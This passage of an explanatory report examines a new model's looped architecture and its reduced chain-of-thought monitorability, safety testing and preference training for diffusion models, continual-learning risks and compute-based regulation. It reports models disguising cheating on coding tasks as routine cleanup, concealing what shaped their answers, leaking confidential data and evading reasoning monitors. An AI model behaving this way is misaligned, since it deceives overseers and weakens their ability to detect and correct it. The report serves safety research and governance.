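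OpenAI gave a bound on depth and more or less acknowledged some looping, but the detailed account of the technique came from the press. Neither Pachocki's post nor the article gave the number of loops. Six days after Astra's release, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated its architecture as a matter of rumour.

### What "within a factor of two" tells outsiders

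OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released that model in March 2023, so Pachocki's figure is a multiple of an unknown number. It is still informative. On Redwood Research's estimate that ordinary scaling increases depth by a factor of about $5^{1/8}$ a year, three and a half years of growth would give

$$5^{3.5/8}\approx 2.0$$

A model without loops could therefore have reached twice GPT-4's depth by September 2026. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is no deeper than expected for a model of its date, and its depth is far below the millions of hidden steps that latent reasoning would allow.

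But looping could help a model reason without writing even if its total depth stayed the same. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country shaped like a boot. An ordinary transformer might work out "Italy" only after it has passed the layers that store facts about currencies. A looped model goes through the same layers again, so it can look up the currency on the second pass. Pachocki's figure rules out a great deal of hidden reasoning, but it doesn't show that the change of architecture had no effect.

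### The monitorability results

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the article. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models.

In each of the tests behind this finding, a second model acts as the monitor and has to work out something about how Astra handled a task. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Some of the tests are the ones with hints and required theorems that Google later used on DiffusionGemma. Others ask the monitor to infer some property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answers with the correct ones and calculates

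$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it clears. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25.

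OpenAI ran the tests with three kinds of monitor and compared the two models at similar lengths of output.

| What the monitor can read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Significantly lower at most lengths |

The improvement in the middle row is only slightly reassuring, because monitors that can read the reasoning still do much better than those that can't. Some of the improvement is also unrelated to openness. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

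Most of the overall decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often lacked the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra scored lower than its predecessor in almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap disappeared.

The gap did not close in two tests. In one, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning looked like an independent medical argument, so the monitor couldn't tell that the opinion had mattered. In the other, the models were given coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Astra tended to describe its cheating as normal tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint.

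Greater depth could explain why a model writes less, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model would use milder words or leave out the patient's opinion. Those changes look more like effects of training.

### The reactions

Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the reported change "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was responding to the article, which he took to mean that Astra's hidden reasoning was limited, and OpenAI had not yet published the system card. His main fear was that a developer that had made a little recurrence work could add more, until the model did nearly all its reasoning in activations. According to Hashim, Pachocki's reply did not completely reassure him.

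Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, first responded with an expletive. His group's scenario *AI 2027* had forecast neuralese for March 2027, and the report seemed to show it arriving early. After Pachocki's clarification, Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low but remained worried that other companies would go further. He urged Pachocki to get an industry-wide monitorability standard set up, with careful technical specifications. His colleague Thomas Larsen called the clarification "great news" because the increase in hidden depth seemed minor.

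One researcher was not alarmed even at first, pointing out that looped transformers had been known for years and that a few loops were much like a few extra layers. The researcher would have been more worried if Astra had run the equivalent of about a hundred forward passes before each token. This researcher's view now looks more accurate about Astra itself, but it doesn't resolve Greenblatt's point about where the technique could lead.

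Pachocki agreed that monitoring was getting worse, but he blamed developments that would have happened without any change of architecture. He listed three in his essay *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

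Even a temporary safeguard is worth protecting if nothing is ready to replace it. Joshua Achiam, known for his safety work at OpenAI, took the view that written reasoning was never a lasting safeguard, which would mean that people who fought over Astra's loops were defending something they would have lost anyway. He may well be right in the long run, but Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that chain-of-thought monitoring was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute.

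### How much of the decline was due to architecture

Korbak and colleagues distinguished between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its tendency to do so. OpenAI thinks both weakened in Astra. Architecture mainly affects the need, but so does better pretraining, and the system card's results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

OpenAI's study of 10 November, whose fifteen authors include Pachocki and Korbak, comes closer to doing so. It linked silent reasoning to better pretraining and some architectural changes. It linked controllability (how well a model can shape its written reasoning when told to) to reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may still write out reasoning it could do silently, and may never use its control over what it writes to hide anything.

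The study makes OpenAI's position in September look a little too simple. Korbak said then that the company attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture. The system card was more careful, ruling out architecture with some confidence only as the cause of the rise in controllability. That is compatible with the November result, where the architectural effect is on silent reasoning. However, OpenAI also found that silent reasoning and controllability had risen together. If a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps has more freedom in what it writes, a change of architecture could raise controllability indirectly.

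In the system card, OpenAI cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra could do without a chain of thought had grown by about an order of magnitude. The institute warned in September that its estimate for Astra might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

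One commentator read the institute's September results as showing that Astra could do tasks of about 30 minutes, and guessed that general improvement alone would have taken it to between 5 and 9 minutes. If that guess is right, most of the jump is unexplained. draganover tried to improve on this estimate by using perplexity to predict how well models perform without written reasoning. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, Astra came out about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, came out about 8 above it on another.

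OpenAI's own graph shows Astra close to the trend. The summary attributes the difference to OpenAI having included Astra when it fitted the line. This matters more than it may seem, because an unusual point pulls the line towards itself and also inflates the measured scatter. If one fits a line to $n$ models, none of them can lie more than

$$\sqrt{n-2}$$

standard deviations from it. With ten models the limit is about 2.8, however extraordinary one of them may be. To find out whether Astra breaks the earlier trend, one has to leave it out of the fit, as draganover did.

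The 6.6 should not be read as a probability, though, because a line through a handful of models can fit them closely by luck, which makes the next model look more unusual than it is. OpenAI also says that, besides the architecture, it changed the mix of pretraining data and how it graded outputs during reinforcement learning between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

Controllability rose in Astra over the course of reinforcement learning, which had not happened in OpenAI's previous models, and this suggests that training was the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise the chain of thought to any significant degree. It had accidentally graded earlier models' reasoning without clear damage, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Indirect pressure seems more likely. If developers train a model's messages to look good, and the model increasingly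 mixes messages with reasoning, the reasoning may start to look good too.

Architecture therefore probably accounts for some of the increase in what Astra can do silently, and perhaps much of it if draganover's analysis holds up. It probably accounts for little of the increase in controllability. Most of the measured drop in monitorability came from Astra writing less, so architecture's contribution could matter a good deal, although OpenAI is right that better pretraining has a similar effect.

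A cleaner test would train two models on the same data, one with loops and one with the same depth in ordinary layers, and compare their silent reasoning at equal perplexity. Only a leading developer could do this at Astra's scale. Outsiders could try a rougher version with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and its looped successor, although those models no doubt differ in other ways.

### How prepared researchers were

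Researchers were best prepared to measure the change. *Monitoring Monitorability* had described OpenAI's tests nine months before Astra's release and shown that the models it tested became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer. This gave good reason to expect that a model that wrote less would be harder to monitor. When OpenAI released the tests in April, it also added scores to the system cards of older models, going back to o3. This baseline allowed OpenAI to report the decline in monitorability on the day Astra came out. The test of controllability dated from March, when OpenAI had found that its models struggled to control their reasoning, a reassuring result that was out of date six months later.

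The norms were weaker. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. But the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues set no limit on recurrence. Constantin describes the paper as asking developers to report changes like Astra's. OpenAI reported the loss of monitorability, but outsiders learned about the likely architectural cause from a leak two days before release, so they had no real chance to test the design or object to it.

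Outside testers had some access before the release, but little time. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how easily monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent. Those tests would have been the most relevant to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

Substitutes for chain-of-thought monitoring were the least ready. OpenAI's main protection was to have monitors read Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, and it extended this monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. But Astra also scored worse on monitorability than its predecessor when the monitor could read everything. OpenAI was still "investigating" methods based on activations. In the meantime, it relied mainly on Astra being better aligned. It reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal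 coding tasks. This could mean that Astra misbehaved about half as often, but a monitor that depends partly on the chain of thought will also raise fewer flags if the model writes less down. The loss of monitorability therefore weakens the evidence for alignment too.

Useful work followed quickly. Redwood Research published its proposal for reporting on architectures nine days after the leak, and OpenAI's study of causes took ten weeks. Bakker and Anwar showed that extra training could restore some monitorability in small test cases. The training also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. Nobody has shown that it works on a model like Astra, and none of this work was available before the model was in wide use.

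Outsiders still can't easily check the most important measurement, because OpenAI can run Astra with its reasoning switched off but said in September that it had no plans to offer customers that setting. draganover has asked all the leading laboratories to publish how their models' abilities without reasoning vary with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. With those figures from several companies, researchers could see whether looped models differ noticeably from others.

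## Whether behavioural tests and alignment training transfer

OpenAI could run its existing monitorability tests on Astra because they need only the text a model produces. Most behavioural tests will run on a new architecture for the same reason, but it is harder to establish whether their scores still mean the same thing.

Suppose researchers test for flattery with 20 questions, such as whether the model would tell a friend that their poem was bad. Among today's language models, those that do badly on the test also praise bad poems from real users. The test is useful because a single tendency produces both the answers and the praise. A different kind of system might learn how to answer questionnaires separately from how to treat users, so it could get full marks and still flatter them.

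To check whether a flattery test works on the new system, researchers could train several versions of the system to flatter users by different amounts and see whether the test ranks them correctly. A wrong ranking would show that the test doesn't work on that system. Even a test that ranks them correctly could miss flattery that develops naturally because, as Hua warned, a flaw that researchers train in may differ from one that develops on its own.

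### Tests that depend on how a model writes

Some tests need a new procedure before they can run on a new kind of model. Researchers often measure social bias by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences, one of which contains a stereotype. CrowS-Pairs, a set of such sentences, dates from when many language models worked by filling in hidden words. For models that write from left to right, *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) instead measures bias by asking the model which of two sentences is more likely.

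Asking a model to choose between two sentences measures something different from comparing the probabilities it gives them, because a model could give the stereotyped sentence a higher probability but avoid choosing it when asked. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) compared bias measures based on token probabilities with one based on textual entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both kinds of measure used the same definitions of bias, but their results differed significantly. A developer who had to replace a test after a change of architecture therefore couldn't simply compare the new scores with the old ones.

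Diffusion models add another difficulty, because whoever runs one has to choose several settings that ordinary models don't have. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, gave three diffusion models questions about pairs of people from different social groups. In half of the questions, the text doesn't give enough information to choose between the two people, so the right answer is neither. If $n_s$ answers to these questions follow the stereotype, $n_a$ go against it and $n_0$ choose neither, the bias score is

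$$\frac{n_s-n_a}{n_s+n_a+n_0}$$

With 40 stereotyped answers, 10 opposite ones and 50 correct ones, the score would be 0.3.

Saito and colleagues ran each model with 24 combinations of settings, which controlled how many words it filled in at once, in what order, and in blocks of what size. Although the weights stayed the same, every model's bias score changed by more than 40% across the settings, and so did the answer to which model was the most biased. Bias scores for ordinary models also vary with the prompt and the sampling settings, so the problem isn't entirely new. But these settings also determine how fast a diffusion model runs. A company that turned up the speed after testing, to save money, would be running a system that nobody had tested. (At the highest speeds some of the variation may be noise, particularly for Dream, which often failed to give its answer in the required format.)

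Training methods for reducing bias in ordinary models also worked on the diffusion models. One method cut LLaDA's bias score on questions about age from 0.465 to 0.118. After this training, the scores still depended on the settings.

### Refusals and harmful answers

Measurements so far suggest that safety training works on diffusion models, at least for plain requests. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the base versions of LLaDA and Dream with the versions trained to follow instructions. Base LLaDA gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful requests, and the trained version did so for 1.3%. For Dream, the shares were 66% and 1.9%. *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that four diffusion models gave harmful answers to at most 3% of plain requests.

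That reassuring figure comes from fairly short answers. Diffusion models start with a fixed number of blanks, so someone has to choose the length in advance. When Mo and colleagues raised it from 256 tokens to 1,024, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from about 1% to about 14%. They also note that almost all existing safety benchmarks were made for ordinary models. Harmful answers were much more common on tests designed around the way diffusion models write. According to *CLASP* (2026), state-space and hybrid models also have weaknesses that pure transformers don't share. A test written for transformers could miss them.

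None of this shows whether a diffusion model is more or less safe than a similar transformer. Google made DiffusionGemma by converting a Gemma 4 model, so the two are an obvious pair to compare. The model card, Google's *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, gives their capability scores to one decimal place, such as 69.1% for DiffusionGemma and 88.3% for Gemma 4 on a mathematics competition. For safety, it reports only "minimal policy violations", the same phrase used in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). That wording is too vague to rule out a moderate loss of safety. Both models have public weights, so outsiders could measure the difference.

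A cleaner comparison would use models trained from scratch. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares a transformer of each kind, trained on the same data with the same computing budget. Such comparisons "remain scarce", and this one covered learning speed and text quality, not safety.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares refusal in transformers, the state-space model Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2. The models represented refusal in similar ways, but researchers had to look for it in a different place in each architecture. A safeguard built on this representation cut the success rate of one type of attack on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%. Refusal training therefore seems to have a similar effect inside models with different architectures, although these models also differ in their training data.

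### What alignment training assumes

Preference learning needs outputs that graders can compare, but these don't have to be text. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from people's comparisons of video clips. For language models, the method also relies heavily on pretraining. A few hundred thousand comparisons can make a model more polite if it has already learned the concept of politeness, but would probably be too few to teach it the concept.

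Training on written principles relies on pretraining even more. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and later judges which of two answers follows them better. The model has to understand a word like "honest" well enough to apply it to new cases. A state-space or diffusion model trained on human text should be able to do this. A system that couldn't write would need a separate language model to judge its actions, and it might learn to fool that judge. If Byrnes is right about brain-like systems, understanding the principles wouldn't motivate such a system to follow them.

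Some honesty training has the model write a confession after finishing a task, reporting whether it broke any rules, and the developer rewards the confession only for being honest. The model needs some access to what it did, which may be a problem for diffusion models. An ordinary transformer writing a confession can draw on the keys and values it stored while doing the task. DiffusionGemma, as Thakoor describes, discards its drafts when it finishes a block and computes new keys and values from the finished text. In the puzzle where it wrote a digit, used it and then replaced it with "Gold", the model would have no record of the digit when writing a confession in a later block. Saving the drafts and showing them to the model might help.

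### Preference training without token-by-token probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, shows how a method can come to depend on architecture. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the developer adjusts the model $\pi$ to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

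where $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the preference formula from the backflip experiment with the reward $r(y)$ replaced by $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$. The original formula didn't depend on what produced the answers. DPO does, because the developer has to calculate how likely the model was to write each one.

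The probability of an answer is easy to calculate for an ordinary model, because it is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.18. State-space, hybrid and looped models also generate one token after another, so the same calculation works for them.

A diffusion model can generate the same text in many ways. If it fills in ten blanks one at a time, there are $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. The exact probability of the text is a sum over all the ways of generating it, and a real answer has far too many to calculate.

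Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, used a substitute called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. They took a finished answer, hid a random share $t$ of its tokens, and added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to the correct hidden tokens. Dividing by $t$ makes up for the tokens left visible. The ELBO is the average over all random choices:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p(y_i\mid\text{visible tokens})\right]\le\log\pi(y)$$

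Suppose half the tokens in an eight-token answer are hidden, and their log-probabilities add up to −2. Dividing by the fraction hidden gives an estimate of $-2/0.5=-4$ for the whole answer. Hiding a different four tokens, including a rare name, might give an estimate of −7. DPO needs four such estimates for each pair of answers, one for each answer under each model, so the noise can easily outweigh the preference the developer wants to teach.

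Zhu and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over more random choices and using a different $t$ for each. They also hid the same tokens when estimating $\pi$ and $\pi_0$. If the hidden tokens are hard to guess, both estimates fall together and the difference between them hardly changes. With four samples per estimate, this cut the variance of the comparison from about 2,184 to 2.2. Their final version used eight samples, which took roughly eight times as much computation as one sample, but still less than 0.5% of that used for pretraining.

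After LLaDA was trained on 350,000 preference pairs, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 62.2 to 66.2. Its score on Arena-Hard, which approximates people's preferences between answers, rose from 10.0 to 14.3. These results show that preference training can work on a diffusion model, but they concern helpfulness more than honesty or harmlessness.

Other papers also use the substitution. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports using it with 1.5 million preference pairs in a family of models with up to 100 billion parameters. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to judgements of single answers, and *LLaDA2.1* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning.

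Researchers disagree about how well the ELBO substitutes for the true probability. Zhu and colleagues consider the gap negligible in a well-trained model. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, argue that it is large enough to harm training and can even make training collapse. They add that a model in use usually fills in its most confident predictions first, rather than filling in blanks at random, so the developer is adjusting a slightly different process from the one that writes the answers. Their objection seems strong for commercial models, because the claim of a negligible gap assumes very small steps, and fast models take a few large ones.

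Tang and colleagues avoid calculating the probability of the answer. They directly adjust the model's guesses for hidden tokens towards those in answers that earned a high reward, and report accuracy up to 19.6% higher than earlier methods on planning tasks. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, follow the steps the model took, including its choices of which hidden tokens to fill in. Their version of LLaDA scored 87.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier method. *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a shortcut that needs less computation because it hides the whole answer and uses a single round of guesses, but Tang and colleagues note that this does worse than the ELBO.

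A developer can also align a transformer first and convert it afterwards, as Google did with DiffusionGemma. Google then did more reinforcement learning, using data adapted from Gemma 4's, so it is hard to tell how much of the original alignment the conversion alone preserved.

### Refusals that don't start at the beginning

Refusal training in ordinary models mostly changes the first few words of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the models' tendency to continue as they began. Once a model has learned to open with "Sorry, I cannot", it needs little further training to complete the refusal. A diffusion model may fill in a later part of its answer before the opening, so developers can't rely on the opening to shape the rest in the same way.

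Wang and colleagues found that safety in LLaDA and Dream depends on when the model settles on a word as well as where the word appears. Signs of a refusal emerged while LLaDA was writing 98% of its unsafe answers, but it kept a refusal word in only 4% of them, compared with 98% of its safe answers. A monitor that read the drafts might therefore pick up warnings missing from the finished text. Wang and colleagues also reduced unsafe answers without retraining by changing the sampling procedure to keep refusal words that appear early and persist. *A2D* (2025) instead redesigns the safety training for models that can write in any order.

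### Models that change after testing

Continual learning poses a harder problem for behavioural tests than any of these architectures does, because test results describe the model only at the time of testing and become less reliable with each later update.

Even rare damage would add up. If each update had an independent 0.1% chance of damaging some safety behaviour, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 updates would be

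$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$$

Real updates aren't independent, and later ones might repair the damage. But copies would also learn different things, so a company with 10,000 business customers might have 10,000 models to test.

Experience with ordinary fine-tuning suggests the worry is justified. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data is harmless. For example, training a model to do better bookkeeping might change weights that its refusals also depend on.

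*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as a kind of forgetting, to which one can apply methods that help networks keep old skills while learning new ones. One well-known method of this sort adds a penalty during training:

$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{0}$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ measures how much performance on a set of old examples depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method protects only what the examples cover. *Continual Safety Alignment* points out that researchers have mostly used such methods to preserve task performance. Adding harmful requests to the examples could help preserve refusals, but nobody knows how to write examples that cover every way of being dishonest. *Continual Safety Alignment* proposes choosing training data by the gradients it produces, because harmless-looking examples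 can cause damaging updates.

These studies concern fine-tuning on data a developer chose. A model that learned continuously from its users would be a harder case, because the developer would have much less control over the data.

An obvious response is to repeat the tests. Testers would have to use a saved copy, because a model that keeps learning would also learn from the test. They would also need to compare each result with the original release, not just the previous test. Suppose a monthly test of 1,000 harmful requests finds that unsafe answers have risen from 1.3% to 2%. The standard error of the difference is

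$$\sqrt{\frac{0.013\times0.987}{1000}+\frac{0.02\times0.98}{1000}}\approx0.0057$$

or about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise of 0.7 points could easily be chance. If the rate rose by the same amount every month, no single month would look alarming, but after a year nearly 10% of answers would be unsafe.

A safety argument for such a model would have to cover how it learns as well as how it behaved on release. The argument might limit how far the weights can move before the next test, or specify when the developer must restore an earlier version. *Loss of Oversight* warns that safety arguments can expire without anyone noticing, and that warning would apply after every update. Restoring an earlier version could also lose a customer months of what the model had learned.

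### How much would need redesigning

The new work needed for the architectures that developers are now adopting seems manageable. Tests that use only finished text run without changes. Preference training needs new mathematics only for diffusion models, and researchers have already published several versions of it. Refusal training for diffusion models also needs a redesign, and its tests should cover the settings and answer lengths that customers will use. This fits Hua's expectations better than Wentworth's.

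There is much less evidence on whether the results can be trusted. None of these studies reports harmfulness figures for both a new architecture and a closely matched transformer, or tests honesty training on anything but an ordinary transformer. Nor do they show whether a questionnaire that predicts behaviour in transformers also predicts it in other systems. The diffusion models in most of the experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are far less capable than the leading models, so they provide little evidence about a system that could recognise a test and behave well only during it.

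## What a change of hardware would do to safety measures

A regulator who can't trust the tests on an unfamiliar system can still ask how much computation went into it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full statement of why computing power, or compute, is a convenient thing to regulate. They listed four properties:

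- **Detectable.** A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- **Excludable.** A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.
- **Quantifiable.** Anyone with the right records can count the operations.
- **Concentrated.** Nvidia then had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that TSMC relied on.

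Sastry and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips, so a government could control these chips without restricting ordinary computers.

### The rules that rest on compute

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers in the format that most AI chips use). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to inspect such models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations.

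The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It relaxed the policy in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. In November it tightened the rules on chips that Chinese and other companies use through third-party data centres abroad. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sellers also need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

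Smugglers have got round these controls on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion, within a year of becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote in mid-November that Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act. Its options include periodic audits and location checks. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after time $t$ puts the chip within a distance of

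$$d\le\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing. Sastry and colleagues discussed mechanisms that would, such as monitoring that reveals only whether a computation follows the rules, but called many of their ideas exploratory.

### How an efficient design slips under a threshold

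If a new architecture needed a tenth of the computation to reach the same ability, a developer could match a model that took $3\times10^{25}$ operations with one that took $3\times10^{24}$. The new model would fall below the European threshold that the old one exceeds, though the two would be equally capable and presumably about equally dangerous.

Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the improvement in algorithms at a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate a tenfold gain takes

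$$16\times\log_2 10\approx53\text{ months}$$

or nearly four and a half years, which gives legislators some time to respond. A shift in architecture could use up that time at once. If it brought the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer, the equivalent of the $3\times10^{25}$ model would take only about $8.5\times10^{22}$ operations. That is below even the $10^{23}$ that the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether something counts as a general-purpose model at all.

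Better chips cause a different problem. A chip that does each operation more cheaply doesn't change the number of operations, so the model stays above the line, but more people can afford to train one. Sastry and colleagues used a chip with a peak of $9.9\times10^{14}$ operations per second, running at 30% of that and costing $5.60 an hour. With those figures, reaching the European threshold would cost

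$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.3\times9.9\times10^{14}}\times\frac{\$5.60}{3600}\approx\$52\text{ million}$$

A tenfold fall in the price of computation would cut the cost of reaching the threshold to about $5 million. The threshold was meant to cover a few rich companies, but it would start to cover many smaller ones.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the leading developers would spend any savings on larger models. As long as more computation keeps helping, the most capable models will still come from a few companies with a great deal of it. This argument is good if the danger comes mainly from the most capable models, but weaker if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, because developers below the threshold would gain that ability sooner.

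Even counting the operations is harder for some architectures. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, describe two methods. One works from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips $n$, the time $t$, each chip's peak speed $p$ and the share of that speed in use $u$. The other works from the model's $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

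$$C=n\,t\,p\,u\qquad\text{or}\qquad C\approx6ND$$

The second formula assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, it gives $6\times10^{24}$ operations, below the European threshold of $10^{25}$. If the model ran all its layers twice, the true figure would be about $1.2\times10^{25}$, above the threshold. Comparing the results of the two methods can catch such errors, but it requires information about the chips used for training.

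### Four kinds of new hardware

The candidates differ greatly in how close they are to wide use and which safety measures they would disrupt. The table's entries are inferences from how each kind of hardware works, because safety researchers have mostly worked with GPUs.

| Hardware | Counting compute | Verifying use | Inspecting activations | Repeating a run | Correcting a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
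| Inference chips | Harder when they help with training | Needs checks on more kinds of chip | Possible if the software allows it | Small differences from GPUs | As now |
| Non-US accelerators | As now, if developers report honestly | Out of reach of American rules | As now, once researchers adapt the software | Small differences from GPUs | As now |
| Chips with built-in weights | Little effect, as they can't train the model | Easier, apart from add-on weights | Needs an outlet in the chip's design | Small differences from GPUs | Mostly needs a new chip |
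| Analogue, photonic and neuromorphic devices | No agreed unit | Harder | Noisy, or only at certain points | Often only on average | Possible, but may vary by device |

**Specialised inference chips** run trained models and are already a large business. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's inference technology, and announced a Groq 3 chip the following March, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). These chips load a model's weights from memory, as GPUs do, so developers can still replace a faulty model.

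Inference has become part of training, because reinforcement learning needs the model to generate a huge number of answers. A company could generate the answers on inference chips in one data centre and adjust the weights on GPUs in another. An inspector who counted only the GPUs would miss much of the computation. California's definition includes computation for reinforcement learning, so the work done on the inference chips would count, but somebody would still have to find it.

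Repeating a run on a different chip gives slightly different results, because computers round their sums and different chips add numbers in different orders. When sums are rounded to three significant digits, $(100+0.4)+0.4$ comes to 100, since each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while $100+(0.4+0.4)$ comes to 101. If two possible next words are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it. Investigators who replayed an agent's misbehaviour on a different chip might therefore fail to reproduce it.

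**Non-US accelerators** would affect technical safety research the least. Google trained its Gemma 3 models on its own TPU chips, and outsiders study them on Nvidia's GPUs without difficulty. They should be able to do the same with a model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The effect on governance could be much larger. American export rules and location checks only work on chips that depend on American technology or on companies willing to cooperate. Johnson notes that China is working to build its own AI chip industry. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that restricting China's access to chips gives it more reason to do this and could lead to a completely separate supply chain, though they thought building one would be extremely difficult. European rules would still apply to a model sold in Europe, whoever made the chips, but the Commission would find it harder to check the developer's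 figures against records from a manufacturer outside its reach.

**Chips with built-in weights** are the most unusual of the new commercial designs. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, builds a model's weights into the chip's transistors, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy the company, and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter if regulators approved. Taalas's first test chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at nearly 17,000 tokens a second, and its second is meant for models of around 20 billion parameters. Models of these sizes are still far smaller than one like GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters.

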